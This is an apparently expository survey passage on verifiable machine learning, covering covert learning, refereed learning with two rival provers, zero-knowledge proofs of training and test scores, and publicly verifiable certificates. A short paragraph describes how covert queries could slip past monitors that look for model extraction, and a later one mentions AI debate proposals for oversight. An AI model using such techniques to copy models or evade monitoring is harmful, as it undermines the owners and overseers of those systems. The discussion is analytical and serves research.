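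The printed algorithm draws a new random matrix for every mask and never sends the matrix. The masked queries are then almost perfectly random strings, so Alice gets only random examples. If she could find the coefficients from those, she would have solved what Canetti and Karchmer call a long-standing open problem.

The mistake does not affect the construction for noisy parities or the idea of mixing learning and test rounds. It does affect two of the three versions in which Bob may alter replies:

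| Alice's random examples | Targets | Secure against | Uses the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob never sees them | functions of about log n unknown bits | any intermediary | no |
| Bob sees them afterwards | any noiseless function | polynomial-time intermediaries | yes |
| Bob sees them in advance | a short OR of ANDs | polynomial-time intermediaries | yes |

In the last version, Alice also masks the examples, because Bob would recognise them if she sent them openly. She then checks whether the decoded replies agree with the known labels more often than chance. Canetti and Karchmer present this version as the first verifiable learning protocol without private examples, but it decodes the replies in the same faulty way.

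### Secrecy without a hardness assumption

The version with fully private examples needs no masks. Alice takes a large set of private random examples, flips one random bit in a small share of the inputs, and sends all the inputs to Bob without labels. If the label of a changed input differs from the original label, the function depends on the flipped bit. Bob never sees the originals of the changed inputs, so all the queries are independent, uniformly random strings to him. He cannot tell which ones Alice changed, however much computing power he has.

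Suppose the target depends on 5 of 100 bits and Alice changes 1% of the inputs. About 11,000 changed inputs are enough to find all five bits with probability above 0.99, so she sends about 1.1 million queries. If Bob alters one reply, there is a 0.99 probability that it contradicts a label she knows.

The secrecy helps little at this size, because Bob also ends up with 1.1 million random examples and can find the right set of five bits himself by trying all 75 million. It helps only when there are too many sets to try.

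Holmgren and Jawale (2023), in *Locally Covert Learning*, avoid hardness assumptions by dividing the queries among k servers. With two servers, for example, the learner could send a random string x to one and x ⊕ eᵢ to the other. Each server sees only random strings, but the learner can compare the two replies to see whether flipping bit i changes the label. Holmgren and Jawale replace such pairs with groups of k queries in which any k − 1 are jointly uniform. Their algorithm learns any function with few nonzero Fourier coefficients, and up to k − 1 colluding servers learn no more than they would from random examples. The number of queries grows exponentially with k, and secrecy is lost if all the servers collude.

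### Trust compared with PAC verification

PAC verification works even against a party with unlimited computing power, but with masked queries, both secrecy and the detection of altered replies depend on learning parity with noise (LPN) being hard. If Bob could solve LPN, he could recognise the learning rounds and alter replies only in those rounds. A fast LPN algorithm discovered years later could not change a model Alice had already learned, but Bob could use it to uncover her queries if he had kept a record of the exchange.

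Unlike covert learning, the protocols for PAC verification do not try to hide what the client learns. In the interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol, the prover knows both the basis and its own answers, so it can run the verifier's list-building step itself. Covert learning also hides Alice's purpose, which may be worth protecting even if she finds nothing. For example, a competitor could learn something just from knowing which molecular features a drug company is testing.

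The same secrecy could help someone copy a model without permission. In a model extraction attack, a customer sends queries to a company's model and trains a copy on the replies. Some companies monitor queries to detect this. Canetti and Karchmer point out that an efficient monitor could not distinguish a covert learner's queries from random examples. But ordinary customers rarely send uniformly random strings, so a company might still find such queries suspicious.

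### Covert learning with quantum data

In the original model, Bob may see random examples of the target. With unlimited computing power he could often learn the target from them, so covert learning of this kind depends on a hardness assumption. A quantum version from October 2025 needs no such assumption. It also treats hiding the learner's strategy and hiding the target as separate goals.

To hide the target, the learner, Alice, uses a private source of data that is weaker than the public one. For example, if the target is a noiseless parity on 100 bits and Alice draws only 93 public examples, about 128 parities still fit them. An eavesdropper can only guess among these, even with unlimited computing power. Alice finds the right one with private statistical queries, but she would need exponentially many if she didn't have the public examples.

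A similar method works for quadratic functions, which are sums modulo 2 of single input bits and products of two input bits. Public measurements on pairs of quantum examples show which products occur but give no information about which single bits do. Alice finds the single bits with n private quantum statistical queries. An eavesdropper has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of guessing the whole function.

To hide her strategy, Alice can ask a remote lab to measure copies of a quantum state in randomly chosen ways. She decides later which properties to calculate from the results, so the lab cannot tell which ones interest her. If each property involves at most k qubits, the number of measurements needed grows as 4^k, but only logarithmically with the number of properties.

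If the queries are quantum states, secrecy against every eavesdropper is impossible for some families of functions. Two protocols therefore assume an eavesdropper with limited abilities. In the first, it sees only the states that come back. Alice puts random signs on the state she sends and removes them from the reply, which looks completely random to anyone who does not know the signs. In the second, the eavesdropper sees the states in both directions but has no quantum memory and acts the same way each time. Alice entangles each query with qubits she keeps. To learn anything, the eavesdropper has to measure the query, which breaks some of the entanglement. Alice can detect this with private classical membership queries. Both protocols need only polynomially many queries.

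## Choosing between two models with two rival provers

In PAC verification, the verifier can ask only one prover, which may be dishonest. A verifier can do much more with two provers if at least one of them is honest. *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) calls this arrangement refereed delegation when a client uses it to check a computation. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) applies it to models that the client can run but not inspect.

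In their example, the models predict the structures of proteins. The client can run two competing models on any protein, but finding the true structure takes an experiment, such as imaging the frozen molecule with an electron microscope. The experiment is the query to the target f. Each prover may be promoting one of the models, h₀ or h₁, and the client wants the one with the smaller error. The verifier's choice must satisfy

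error(chosen model) ≤ α · min(error(h₀), error(h₁)) + η

with high probability, provided at least one prover follows the protocol. Here η is the additive allowance that earlier sections called ε, and ε now describes the multiplicative factor, α = 1 + ε. The benchmark class has shrunk to two given models, so the winner may still be poor. On the other hand, the verifier always ends up with a model, because a hostile prover cannot force it to reject.

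### Why one query is enough

Suppose α = 1 and η = 0.01, and the client counts each prediction as simply right or wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 92,000 random proteins are enough to pick the better model with probability 0.99 whenever the errors differ by more than one percentage point. A client working alone would need an experiment for every protein on which the models disagree. With two provers, it proceeds as follows:

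1. The verifier draws the 92,000 inputs and sends them to both provers.
2. Each prover returns the target's value at every input.
3. If the two lists match, the verifier uses them.
4. If they differ, it picks one input where they differ and queries the target there. It throws away the list with the wrong value and uses the other.
5. It counts each model's mistakes and picks the model with fewer.

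One of the lists comes from an honest prover and is entirely correct, so if the lists match, both are correct. If they differ, whether on one protein or 500, a single query about one of those proteins shows which prover lied, and the verifier can trust everything the other one sent.

A single prover has no rival to point out where it lies, so the verifier has to look for the lies itself. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* proves that, with a single prover, the verifier needs at least on the order of 1/g evaluations to check a claimed error rate with a tolerance of g, or about 100 for g = 0.01. A second prover reduces the number of evaluations to one, but the verifier still has to draw all the inputs.

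### Models that differ on very few inputs

Where the two models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the inputs on which they disagree can decide between them. Call the set of these inputs S. Suppose the labels are yes or no, the inputs are uniform, and the error of h₁ is more than 1 + ε times that of h₀. On S, exactly one model is wrong at each input. If h₀ is wrong on a share w of S, then h₁ is wrong on the remaining 1 − w. The difference between their errors, relative to the size of S, is 1 − 2w, and it must exceed ε times the error of h₀, which is at least εw on the same scale. So

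1 − 2w > εw, and therefore w < 1/(2 + ε)

For ε = 0.1, the better model is wrong on less than 47.6% of S and the worse one on more than 52.4%. About 4,100 random inputs from S are enough to tell which is which with probability 0.99, however small S is. (With more than two possible labels, both models can be wrong at the same input. The proof by Canetti and colleagues treats the two mistakes as mutually exclusive, but the gap between the models' error rates on S is at least as large without that assumption, so the result still holds.)

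If S contains at least one in every thousand inputs, the verifier can find 4,100 members by running both models on a little over four million random inputs. But if the models disagree on only a trillion of the 10³⁰ possible 100-bit inputs, a random input lands in S about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. The provers may know S, but a dishonest one would send only the members that favour its own model.

The choice between such similar models matters only if the better one is almost perfect. With ε = 0.1 and S this small, either choice meets the goal unless the better model's error is below about one in 10¹⁷. Canetti and colleagues have in mind uses such as medical imaging and finance, where very small errors can have large consequences.

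### Counting the disagreements

To sample fairly from S, the verifier first needs to know how many inputs S contains. Canetti and colleagues find this number with a method they call certifiable sum. One prover claims a total and says how it divides between the two halves of the domain, the inputs that start with 0 and those that start with 1. The other prover picks a half for which the claim is false, if there is one. The provers repeat this step on the chosen half until a single input remains, which the verifier checks itself.

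Suppose the inputs have three bits and S = {001, 100, 110}. Model h₀ is wrong only at 001, while h₁ is wrong at 100 and 110. A prover promoting h₁ wants to hide 110, so it claims that S has two members:

| Inputs in question | Claimed count | Claim for each half | True count in each half | Honest prover picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all eight | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 | inputs starting with 1 |
| 100, 101, 110, 111 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | inputs starting with 11 |
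| 110, 111 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 110 |

The verifier runs both models on 110, sees that they disagree, and rejects the claim. Two true parts cannot add up to a false total, so however the dishonest prover divides its total, every round leaves at least one false claim for the honest prover to pick. For 100-bit inputs, the protocol takes 100 rounds.

The provers then swap roles. The honest prover's counts are all correct, so its claim passes whichever halves the other prover picks. The verifier thus learns the exact size of S with certainty.

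### Sampling from the disagreements

Once the verifier knows that S has three members, it picks a random number from 1 to 3 and asks both provers for that member of S, counting in numerical order. Suppose the number is 2, the honest prover answers 100, and the dishonest one answers 110. For each answer, the verifier first checks that the models disagree there. It then uses certifiable sum to count the members of S that come before the answer. There should be one. Only 001 comes before 100, so the verifier accepts 100. Both 001 and 100 come before 110, so it rejects 110.

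Neither prover can influence the sample, because the verifier picks the number and only one answer is correct. The verifier draws as many samples as it needs, gets the target's values from the provers as before, and chooses the model with fewer mistakes. In the example, h₀ is wrong on a third of the samples and h₁ on two thirds.

The result has error at most 1 + ε times that of the better model, with no additive term. The verifier can also ask the provers for the models' outputs, so it needs only one query in total, to the target or to one of the models. The communication is of order (1 + 1/ε²) times a polynomial in n. For 100-bit inputs and ε = 0.1, the provers send about 60 megabytes of counts. Most of this seems avoidable. If the provers name the same member of S, it must be correct, since one of them is honest. If they name different members, certifiable sum identifies the liar, and the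 verifier can rely on the other prover afterward. The verifier then needs to settle only one dispute, and about 100 kilobytes of answers are enough for the rest.

According to Canetti and colleagues, a verifier with one prover would have to query the target at almost every input to get a comparable guarantee. *How to Avoid Debate* gives an intuition for a similar impossibility result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. If a computation's result depends on every oracle answer being correct, a verifier with a single prover has to check every answer.

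### Other distributions and other kinds of error

The factor of 1 + ε also holds for inputs that are not uniformly distributed, if the parties can look up the probability of any input. The verifier then adds up probabilities instead of counting. Suppose the three members of S have probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The verifier picks a random number between 0 and 0.6, and the provers name the input at which the running total passes that number. If the number is 0.25, they name the second input, which covers the range from 0.1 to 0.3.

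Sometimes the size of an error matters. Suppose h₀ is off by one unit on a thousand proteins where h₁ is right, but h₁ is off by 10,000 units on one protein where h₀ is right. If all proteins are equally likely, the total loss of h₁ is ten times that of h₀. A random sample of a hundred disagreements would probably miss the one protein that h₁ gets wrong, so h₁ would look perfect.

Canetti and colleagues therefore sample each input in proportion to its probability times the distance between the two predictions. In the example, the bad protein makes up 91% of the samples. For each sample, the verifier calculates each model's share of their combined loss, then chooses the model with the smaller average share.

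This guarantees a loss at most 3 + ε times that of the better model, for any loss that satisfies the triangle inequality. Suppose the better model has an average loss of 1 and the other more than 3 + ε. By the triangle inequality, the average distance between their predictions is more than 2 + ε. The better model's average share is at most its loss divided by that distance, which is less than 1/(2 + ε) and so below one half. If the worse model's loss is less than 3 times the better model's, this argument does not show that the share stays below one half, and the verifier may pick the worse model.

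### How much work the honest prover has to do

An honest prover with no special knowledge of the models has to run both of them on every input to count S. For 100-bit inputs, that is about 10³⁰ evaluations of each model, so the high-precision protocol is not doubly efficient.

Canetti and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in general. Suppose each model answers 1 at a single secret input and 0 everywhere else, and the target equals one of them. That model then has zero error, and any multiple of zero is zero, so the verifier must choose it. The models look identical until someone queries one of the two secret inputs, and finding one takes on the order of 2ⁿ queries.

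Reading the models' code does not solve the problem. Given a 3-SAT formula φ, suppose one model computes "φ and x₁", the other computes "φ and not x₁", and the target is one of the two, chosen at random. If φ is satisfiable, the models differ, and the protocol must identify the target with probability at least ⅔. If φ is unsatisfiable, both models always answer 0, and the verifier is right only half of the time. Anyone can therefore decide whether φ is satisfiable by running all three parties many times and counting the correct choices.

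The provers or the verifier must therefore take nearly as much time as the fastest algorithm for 3-SAT. Canetti and colleagues assumed that 3-SAT takes exponential time, in which case the protocol does too. Even without that assumption, a polynomial-time protocol can exist only if 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm. The bound of 2ⁿ queries for models that nobody can inspect doesn't depend on any such assumption.

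The provers can be efficient if they know enough about the models. Suppose both models depend only on the same 30 of 1,000 bits, and the provers know which ones. They can then compare the models on all 2³⁰ (about a billion) settings of those bits. If the models differ on just one setting, a client would need on the order of a billion queries to find it without provers, but only one with them.

The protocols with an additive allowance need no such knowledge. The provers only have to look up the target at the inputs they receive.

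### A verifier who cannot query

The verifier in PAC verification has only random examples and cannot make even one query to the target. Canetti and colleagues prove that such a verifier needs at least on the order of 1/η labelled examples, even if it has two provers and fully knows the models and the input probabilities.

In the hard case, the two models differ on a single input that appears with probability about η, and the target equals one of the models. The dishonest prover behaves exactly as an honest one would if the target were the other model, so the verifier cannot tell which prover is honest until that input appears among its examples. For η = 0.001, the chance of this in 100 examples is less than 10%, so the verifier does little better than guessing at random.

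That input distribution is not uniform, but the same argument works for uniform inputs if the models differ on about an η fraction of them. The bound grows without limit as η approaches zero, so a verifier with only random examples cannot use the high-precision protocol. Query delegation with a single prover already works with on the order of log(1/δ)/η labelled examples, so a second prover can save very few labels here.

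A similar bound applies to a verifier who can query the target but does not know how likely each input is. Suppose each model is wrong at one input, and only one of these two inputs ever occurs, with a probability of about η. Queries don't help, because the verifier already knows where each model is wrong. It needs on the order of 1/η samples to learn which of the two inputs occurs. The bound applies to the protein example if the client has a supply of proteins but no formula for their probabilities. If the inputs are uniform, the verifier knows their probabilities and the bound does not apply.

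Random examples are enough for coarser comparisons, and a second prover then removes the main difficulty of PAC verification. In the withheld-parity example, an honest rival would name the hidden parity, and the verifier could use a few dozen random examples to confirm that it is the better hypothesis. More generally, each prover can submit the best hypothesis it can find, and the verifier keeps the one with the lower measured error. If one prover is honest and able to find a nearly optimal hypothesis, the verifier ends up with one too. The verifier needs on the order of 1/η² random examples and no further interaction, even if the labels are noisy. This is an inference from the definitions, not a theorem of Canetti and colleagues.

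### If neither prover is honest

Two colluding provers can defeat the simple protocol by sending the same false list. The verifier sees no disagreement, so it never makes its query, and it picks whichever model they prefer. In certifiable sum, the second prover does not point out the false half.

The verifier can protect itself by checking some labels at random. With yes-or-no labels, the provers have to falsify at least 0.5% of them to reverse a difference of one percentage point. Checking about 920 random labels would catch this with probability 0.99. However, this requires about 920 experiments instead of one, which is on the order of 1/η, as with a single prover.

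In the older theory of multi-prover proofs, every prover may lie, but the provers must not communicate during the protocol. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) notes that a verifier cannot check that two provers are independent, so practical uses always require some trust. In refereed learning, the verifier instead has to trust that one of the provers is honest. The provers don't need to be isolated, and the dishonest one may read everything the honest one sends, because each check has only one correct answer.

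The honest prover must also be competent. If it does not know how many disagreements each half contains, it cannot pick the half whose claimed count is false, and the lie goes undetected. *How to Avoid Debate* raises this objection to AI safety proposals in which two AI models debate in front of a human judge. These proposals assume that the models have equal abilities and proper incentives, and that one of them is truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi think these assumptions may be unrealistic.

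Canetti and colleagues write that their guarantees "appear to" hold when both provers are self-interested but have opposite goals. Each would then want to expose lies that favour the other's model. In the simple protocol, however, once a query has exposed one prover, the verifier believes everything the other says, so the winner of the first dispute can lie about all the remaining inputs. They suggest adding a second query at the end, when the exposed prover may accuse its rival of one false answer and the verifier checks it. If the accusation is true, the verifier knows that both have lied, but it has no reliable labels left. The threat of this check should deter the winner from lying, unless it has paid its rival to keep quiet.

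Their evidence that competition keeps provers honest comes partly from debate systems and partly from a commercial application of refereed delegation, *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025). *Verde* describes a system in which several companies run the same training program. If the results differ, a referee finds the first training step at which they diverge, then the first operation within that step, and recomputes only that operation. This takes less than ten times as much computation as running the program once, whereas cryptographic proofs take at least 10,000 times as much. But Arun and colleagues list incentives among the problems still to solve before practical use. They also call for a large pool of trainers who are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, for example by renting the same data centre. Their paper therefore offers little evidence about how self-interested provers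 behave.

Even two honest provers can disagree. Different chips add numbers in different orders and round the results differently, so Arun and colleagues had to write software that fixes the order. Two laboratories that measure the same protein may also get slightly different structures. The protocols of Canetti and colleagues assume that the target has one exact value at each input, so a verifier could mistake an honest laboratory for a liar. For a single prover, *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* gives a protocol that tolerates such differences if they are small enough. For example, if the two parties' yes-or-no evaluations differ on 1% of inputs, the tolerance for the claimed error rate must exceed two percentage points.

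## Buying a model from an outside trainer

A company that sells a trained model can make three claims about it: that it carried out the training the buyer paid for, that the model reaches a stated score on a test, or that the model is close to the best available. PAC verification deals with the third claim. The other two are easier to define for neural networks, and researchers have built working proof systems for parts of them.

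### Proving that the training took place

A proof of training shows that a model results from running a given procedure on a given data set. Sellers want to keep their data secret, and often the model's weights too, so most systems use zero-knowledge proofs. These convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The seller first publishes commitments to its data and initial weights. A commitment is a short string that hides the committed values but matches only one version of them, so the seller can't change them later. For each training step, the seller proves that the new weights follow from the old ones and the next batch of data. The proof covers the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions; the backward pass, which computes how each weight contributed to the error; and the weight update.

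Most of the work in these steps is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns takes a billion multiplications, but checking a claimed product takes far fewer. The proof system treats each matrix as the values of a polynomial over a finite field and tests the claimed relation at a random point. Different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so one wrong entry in the product almost certainly makes the test fail. For functions such as exponentials, the seller proves that every input-output pair appears in a public table. The seller can also use the Fiat–Shamir transformation to produce the proof without messages from the verifier, by computing the verifier's random choices as hashes of everything the seller has sent so far.

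*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that most early proofs of training dealt with simple models such as decision trees. Proofs for neural networks take much more computation. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an earlier system called Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove a single training iteration of an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. At that speed, proving 10,000 iterations would take 102 days.

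Newer systems handle larger models by proving only fine-tuning. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, one training step on a single example takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove on one graphics processor, plus 156 to 554 seconds for the commitments. The buyer can verify the step in under four seconds. For the slowest model, the proofs and commitments for 10,000 such steps would take the seller 93 days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports shorter times of 17 to 31 seconds per step. It also combines the proofs for a whole run into one proof of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can check in 0.2 seconds.

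The largest training runs are far beyond these systems. Graphics processors round their results, whereas the proofs use exact arithmetic in a finite field, so they cover a slightly different computation from the one that produced the model. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite an estimate that the usual methods would add about 500,000 times the cost of training. For a run that costs $100 million, that is $50 trillion. They propose a cheaper design, meant mainly for regulators:

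1. Before training, the developer publishes commitments to the data, the initial weights and the architecture.
2. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results. Meanwhile, a device that the auditor trusts records hashes of the traffic between machines.
3. The auditor picks steps to challenge. For each one, the developer repeats the computation and proves that it matches the hashes.

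Without the traffic records, a developer could invent a consistent history of a run that never happened. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that these preparations would add 2–10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs themselves. Most of the increase comes from forcing the processors to do arithmetic in a fixed order. Nobody has built the system yet, and its designers expect a proof of concept to take about three years. They list 13 open problems, including how to cover reinforcement learning.

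Checking a random sample of steps takes less computation than proving all of them, but it can miss an isolated change. If 1% of the steps are false, 460 random challenges have a 99% chance of including at least one false step. If only one step in 100,000 is false, the chance is below 0.5%.

### A correct run can still produce a poor model

Even a complete proof of training doesn't rule out skewed data or an unlucky run, as Goldwasser and colleagues objected. Suppose a clinic buys a disease-prediction model from a company. One in five of the clinic's patients has the disease, but only one in fifty patients in the company's records does. Training might then produce a model that calls everyone healthy. This model would misdiagnose 2% of the company's patients and 20% of the clinic's, but the proof of training would still be valid. Because the proof hides the records, the clinic couldn't see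 what went wrong.

The outcome of training also depends on random choices, such as the initial weights. A seller who makes these choices can train several models and prove that it correctly carried out whichever run it prefers, including one that produced a bad model. Drawing the random numbers from a public source would prevent this, but the run could still produce a bad model by chance.

The proof stops the seller from cutting the training short or replacing the data after committing to it. It can also support claims that the seller filtered certain content out of the data or used a certain amount of computation. Regulators may care about the amount of computation whether or not the model is good. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations but relies on developers to report their own figures.

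These guarantees are also weaker than soundness in PAC verification, which holds against provers with unlimited computing power. In zkLoRA, a seller who could compute discrete logarithms efficiently could change the data it had committed to without detection.

### Proving a test score

A buyer who receives the model can measure its error with an ordinary held-out test. It needs a proof if the seller keeps the model on its own servers, since the seller could then answer the test with a better model than the one it later provides. Liang and colleagues address this with a particular order of steps:

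1. The buyer decides what to measure, such as how well the model predicts the next word.
2. The seller commits to the model's weights.
3. The buyer chooses the test texts.
4. The seller runs the model on them and proves that the committed weights produce the claimed score.

The seller can't tailor the weights to the test because it commits to them before it sees the texts. The proof covers one run of the model and none of its training, so the computation it requires does not depend on how long the training took. For a text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), Liang and colleagues give proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification takes less than half a second. They obtained these figures by adding up measurements of separate operations on artificial data, not by timing a complete proof.

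The test in the second section needed about 11,500 examples to tell an error of 8% from one of 10%. If each example needs its own proof at 50 seconds, the seller needs almost a week on one processor, or 17 days for the model with 13 billion parameters, which is much less computation than proving the training would take.

### Sharing the work of evaluation

Sometimes running the model is easy but judging its answers takes a lot of work, for example when doctors have to read them. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* gives protocols in which the seller does most of the judging and the buyer checks a small part of it. The protocols do not hide the model, and both parties can run it.

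Suppose the seller claims that 10% of the model's answers contain a mistake. The buyer wants to accept the claim if the true rate is at most 12% and reject it if the rate is above 17%. The difference between these limits, g = 0.05, determines how much work the check takes. In the simplest protocol, the buyer draws about 17,000 real questions and sends them to the seller, who returns a verdict on the model's answer to each one. The buyer rejects if the reported rate is above 14.5%. Otherwise, it judges about 370 randomly chosen answers itself and rejects if any of the seller's verdicts on them is wrong.

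If the true rate is above 17%, the rate among the 17,000 answers is very probably above 15.75%. To report 14.5% or less, the seller must then falsify at least 1.25% of the verdicts, and checking 370 verdicts exposes a false one with probability 0.99. Overall, the buyer decides correctly with probability at least 0.98.

By Hoeffding's inequality, a buyer working alone would need about 3,700 questions for the same confidence. The seller's help therefore saves nine tenths of the judging but requires more than four times as many questions:

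| Arrangement | Questions the buyer collects | Answers the buyer judges | Answers the seller judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer alone | 3,700 | 3,700 | none |
| With the seller, real questions | 17,000 | 370 | 17,000 |
| With the seller, generated questions | 370 | 370 | 17,000 |

The number of real questions must grow as 1/g², whatever the seller does, unless the rates are close to 0 or 1. A dishonest seller can behave exactly like an honest seller who was given easier questions, and the buyer can learn how hard the real questions are only from their own sample.

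This requirement is unnecessary if a public program generates the questions from random numbers. The two parties can take those numbers from a lottery held after the seller has fixed the model. Everyone can then reconstruct the same 17,000 questions, and each buyer generates only the ones it checks. The seller can also reuse its work. By the formula in the proof, about 26,500 questions are enough for 20 criteria, such as accuracy or the rate of harmful answers, and any number of buyers can check the results. Until the seller has reported its verdicts, each buyer must keep secret which answers it will check.

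The result then applies only to generated questions. If the probability of every event differs by at most one percentage point between generated and real questions, the overall mistake rate also differs by at most one point. The difference can be much larger within small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the generated questions, the bound allows its mistake rate to differ by up to 50 points.

### When buyer and seller judge differently

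Two doctors may disagree about whether an answer contains a mistake, so a single contradiction does not prove that the seller lied. For this case, *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* uses a method similar to certifiable sum from the previous section. The seller states the total number of mistakes and repeatedly splits it between two halves of the answers. There is no honest rival to point out a half with a false count, so the buyer secretly picks one answer at random and follows the halves that contain it.

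Suppose 3 of 8 answers contain mistakes but the seller claims only 1. The claimed total is too low by 2, so however the seller divides it, the value it ends up giving for the buyer's answer is wrong with probability at least 2/8. The buyer repeats this many times, counts how often its own judgment differs from the seller's, and rejects if they differ more often than honest disagreement would explain.

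If honest judges disagree on 1% of the answers in the example above, the proof's formulas require about 227,000 questions to tolerate that disagreement, and the buyer has to judge about 8,500 of them. A buyer that judged everything itself would need about 10,200 questions to allow for the same disagreement. The seller's help saves the buyer very little judging here, though it would save more if the buyer wanted a more precise result and the judges disagreed less often.

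### A certificate for every buyer

An interactive protocol convinces only the buyer who takes part in it. In the interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol, the buyer can trust the seller's answers because it kept its examples and one index secret. A second buyer who reads the messages afterwards cannot know whether the first buyer shared those secrets with the seller. The second buyer has to run the protocol again, and in the earlier example the seller would have to answer another 1.8 × 10¹⁴ queries. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) adds that the first buyer's data may not represent the second buyer's needs.

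They therefore have the seller publish a certificate that anyone can check against their own data. The certificate works for statistical query algorithms, as Mutreja and Shafer's interactive protocol does, but there the prover answers each verifier's queries anew. For an algorithm that tolerates errors of up to τ in the answers, the new method works as follows:

1. The seller runs the algorithm, answers each query from its own data to within τ/3, and writes down the answers.
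2. It publishes the model together with the list of answers.
3. The buyer runs the algorithm again using the published answers. This tells it what the queries were, and it rejects if the result is not the published model.
4. The buyer answers all the queries from its own examples, also to within τ/3. It rejects if any answer differs from the published one by more than 2τ/3.

If the buyer accepts, every published answer is within τ of the true value for the buyer's own population. The algorithm could therefore have produced the same model on that population, whatever data the seller used.

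For example, suppose an algorithm searches for the median level of a substance in patients' blood, and τ is 0.03. It first queries the share of patients with a level below 50. The seller answers 0.62, so the median must be lower, and the algorithm next tries 25. The answer is 0.31, so it tries 37.5, gets 0.48 and stops. A clinic whose own data give shares of 0.61, 0.32 and 0.48 accepts the result.

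Another clinic might find shares of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.49. It has to reject the certificate because its first answer differs by 0.07, even though 37.5 is a good estimate of the median for its patients too. Ngo and Kim only guarantee that an honest certificate passes if the buyer and the seller have the same distribution. A seller with many different customers may therefore have honest certificates rejected, and the risk grows with the number of queries.

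### Why checking the answers takes less data

Chance patterns in a sample can mislead a learner who uses the same examples for many queries, because each answer reflects some of these patterns and later queries depend on earlier answers. With the best known methods, k such queries take on the order of √k/τ² examples, up to logarithmic factors. The buyer avoids this problem because the published answers fix all the queries before it looks at its own data, so it needs only on the order of log(k)/τ² examples.

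With τ = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 6,500 examples are enough for the buyer to check 10,000 queries with 99% confidence, and about 8,600 are enough for a million. Going from 10,000 to a million queries multiplies the seller's requirement by at least ten.

The buyer saves data but not computation, since it has to run the algorithm again. For a large neural network, this removes much of the benefit of outsourcing. Ngo and Kim count gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, among the algorithms that can work with statistical queries. But a network with 1.3 billion weights needs at least one average per weight at every step. Over 100,000 steps, the certificate would contain at least 1.3 × 10¹⁴ numbers, or 130 terabytes at one byte each. The buyer would also have to compute the gradients on its own examples at every step, which is a large training run.

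### Random choices and other limits

If the algorithm makes random choices, the seller could pick ones that lead to a bad model. To prevent this, Ngo and Kim use the Fiat–Shamir transformation, which takes the random bits from a hash of the answers so far. A dishonest seller can still change its answers slightly, within the permitted tolerance, and see what random bits result. If one choice in a thousand leads to a bad model, a seller who tries a few thousand variations will probably find one. The original algorithm must therefore fail extremely rarely, and the protection weakens exponentially with the number of times the algorithm draws new random bits.

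The theorem for randomized algorithms therefore allows only a constant number of such draws. It covers a network that starts from random weights and then uses all the data at every step, but not the usual practice of drawing a new random batch for each step. The algorithm must also succeed even when the errors in the answers depend on its random choices. Soundness holds only against sellers with limited computing power, and the proof treats the hash function as perfectly random. Algorithms without random choices need none of these assumptions.

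Learning parities takes exponentially many statistical queries, so a seller could not use such a certificate to show that it had not withheld a parity.

A more general obstacle to certifying that a model is near the best in a benchmark class is the number of queries required. Checking B queries takes on the order of log(B)/τ² examples. Mutreja and Shafer proved that when the distribution is unknown, verifying a class of VC dimension d takes at least on the order of √d/ε² examples. If τ is about equal to ε, log(B) must therefore be at least on the order of √d. For d = 10,000, with constants set to 1, that means at least about 2¹⁰⁰ queries.

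What the buyer learns from a feasible certificate thus depends on the algorithm. If the algorithm always finds a nearly optimal model, then the seller's model is nearly optimal. Gradient descent on a neural network has no such guarantee. A certificate for gradient descent would answer the objection about skewed data, because the buyer checks the averages on its own population. But the run could still have ended in a poor solution.

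### How commercial training differs from the theory

**Inputs are not uniform.** Neighbouring pixels in a photograph, for example, are often nearly equal. With such data, the protocols for uniform inputs, including interactive Goldreich–Levin, are no longer sound. Query delegation, test scores and Ngo and Kim's certificates work for any distribution from which the buyer has examples. They guarantee only average performance, and a trainer can leave a model with behaviour that tests on ordinary inputs do not detect.

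When labels are noisy or contested, protocols that treat a contradiction as proof of a lie may reject an honest trainer (a loss of completeness). Verifying that no much better model exists can also become infeasible unless the buyer knows quite precisely how noisy the labels are, as Caro and colleagues showed for parities.

When labels are noisy, a test score remains valid but becomes harder to interpret. If 10% of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, a perfect model scores 90%, and a buyer who sees a score of 85% may not know how much of the shortfall comes from the model's errors. Ngo and Kim's certificates tolerate noise because they compare averages rather than individual labels. Where experts disagree about the right answer, the buyer first has to decide whose judgment to use.

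If the benchmark class is a family of neural networks, the guarantee of being close to the best is lost even when the seller is honest. If a doubly efficient protocol gave this guarantee, anyone could run both the honest seller's program and the buyer's, and so learn the whole family efficiently. But polynomial-size neural networks can compute everything that polynomial-size circuits can, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient learner exists for such circuits. Restricting the target or the inputs might avoid this problem, but nobody has a guarantee of this kind for the networks that companies sell.

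A buyer can choose a smaller benchmark class, such as small decision trees. The buyer then learns that the model is about as good as the best small tree, though another network might be far better. The buyer can also compare the model with what a particular algorithm would have produced, or with a rival company's model.

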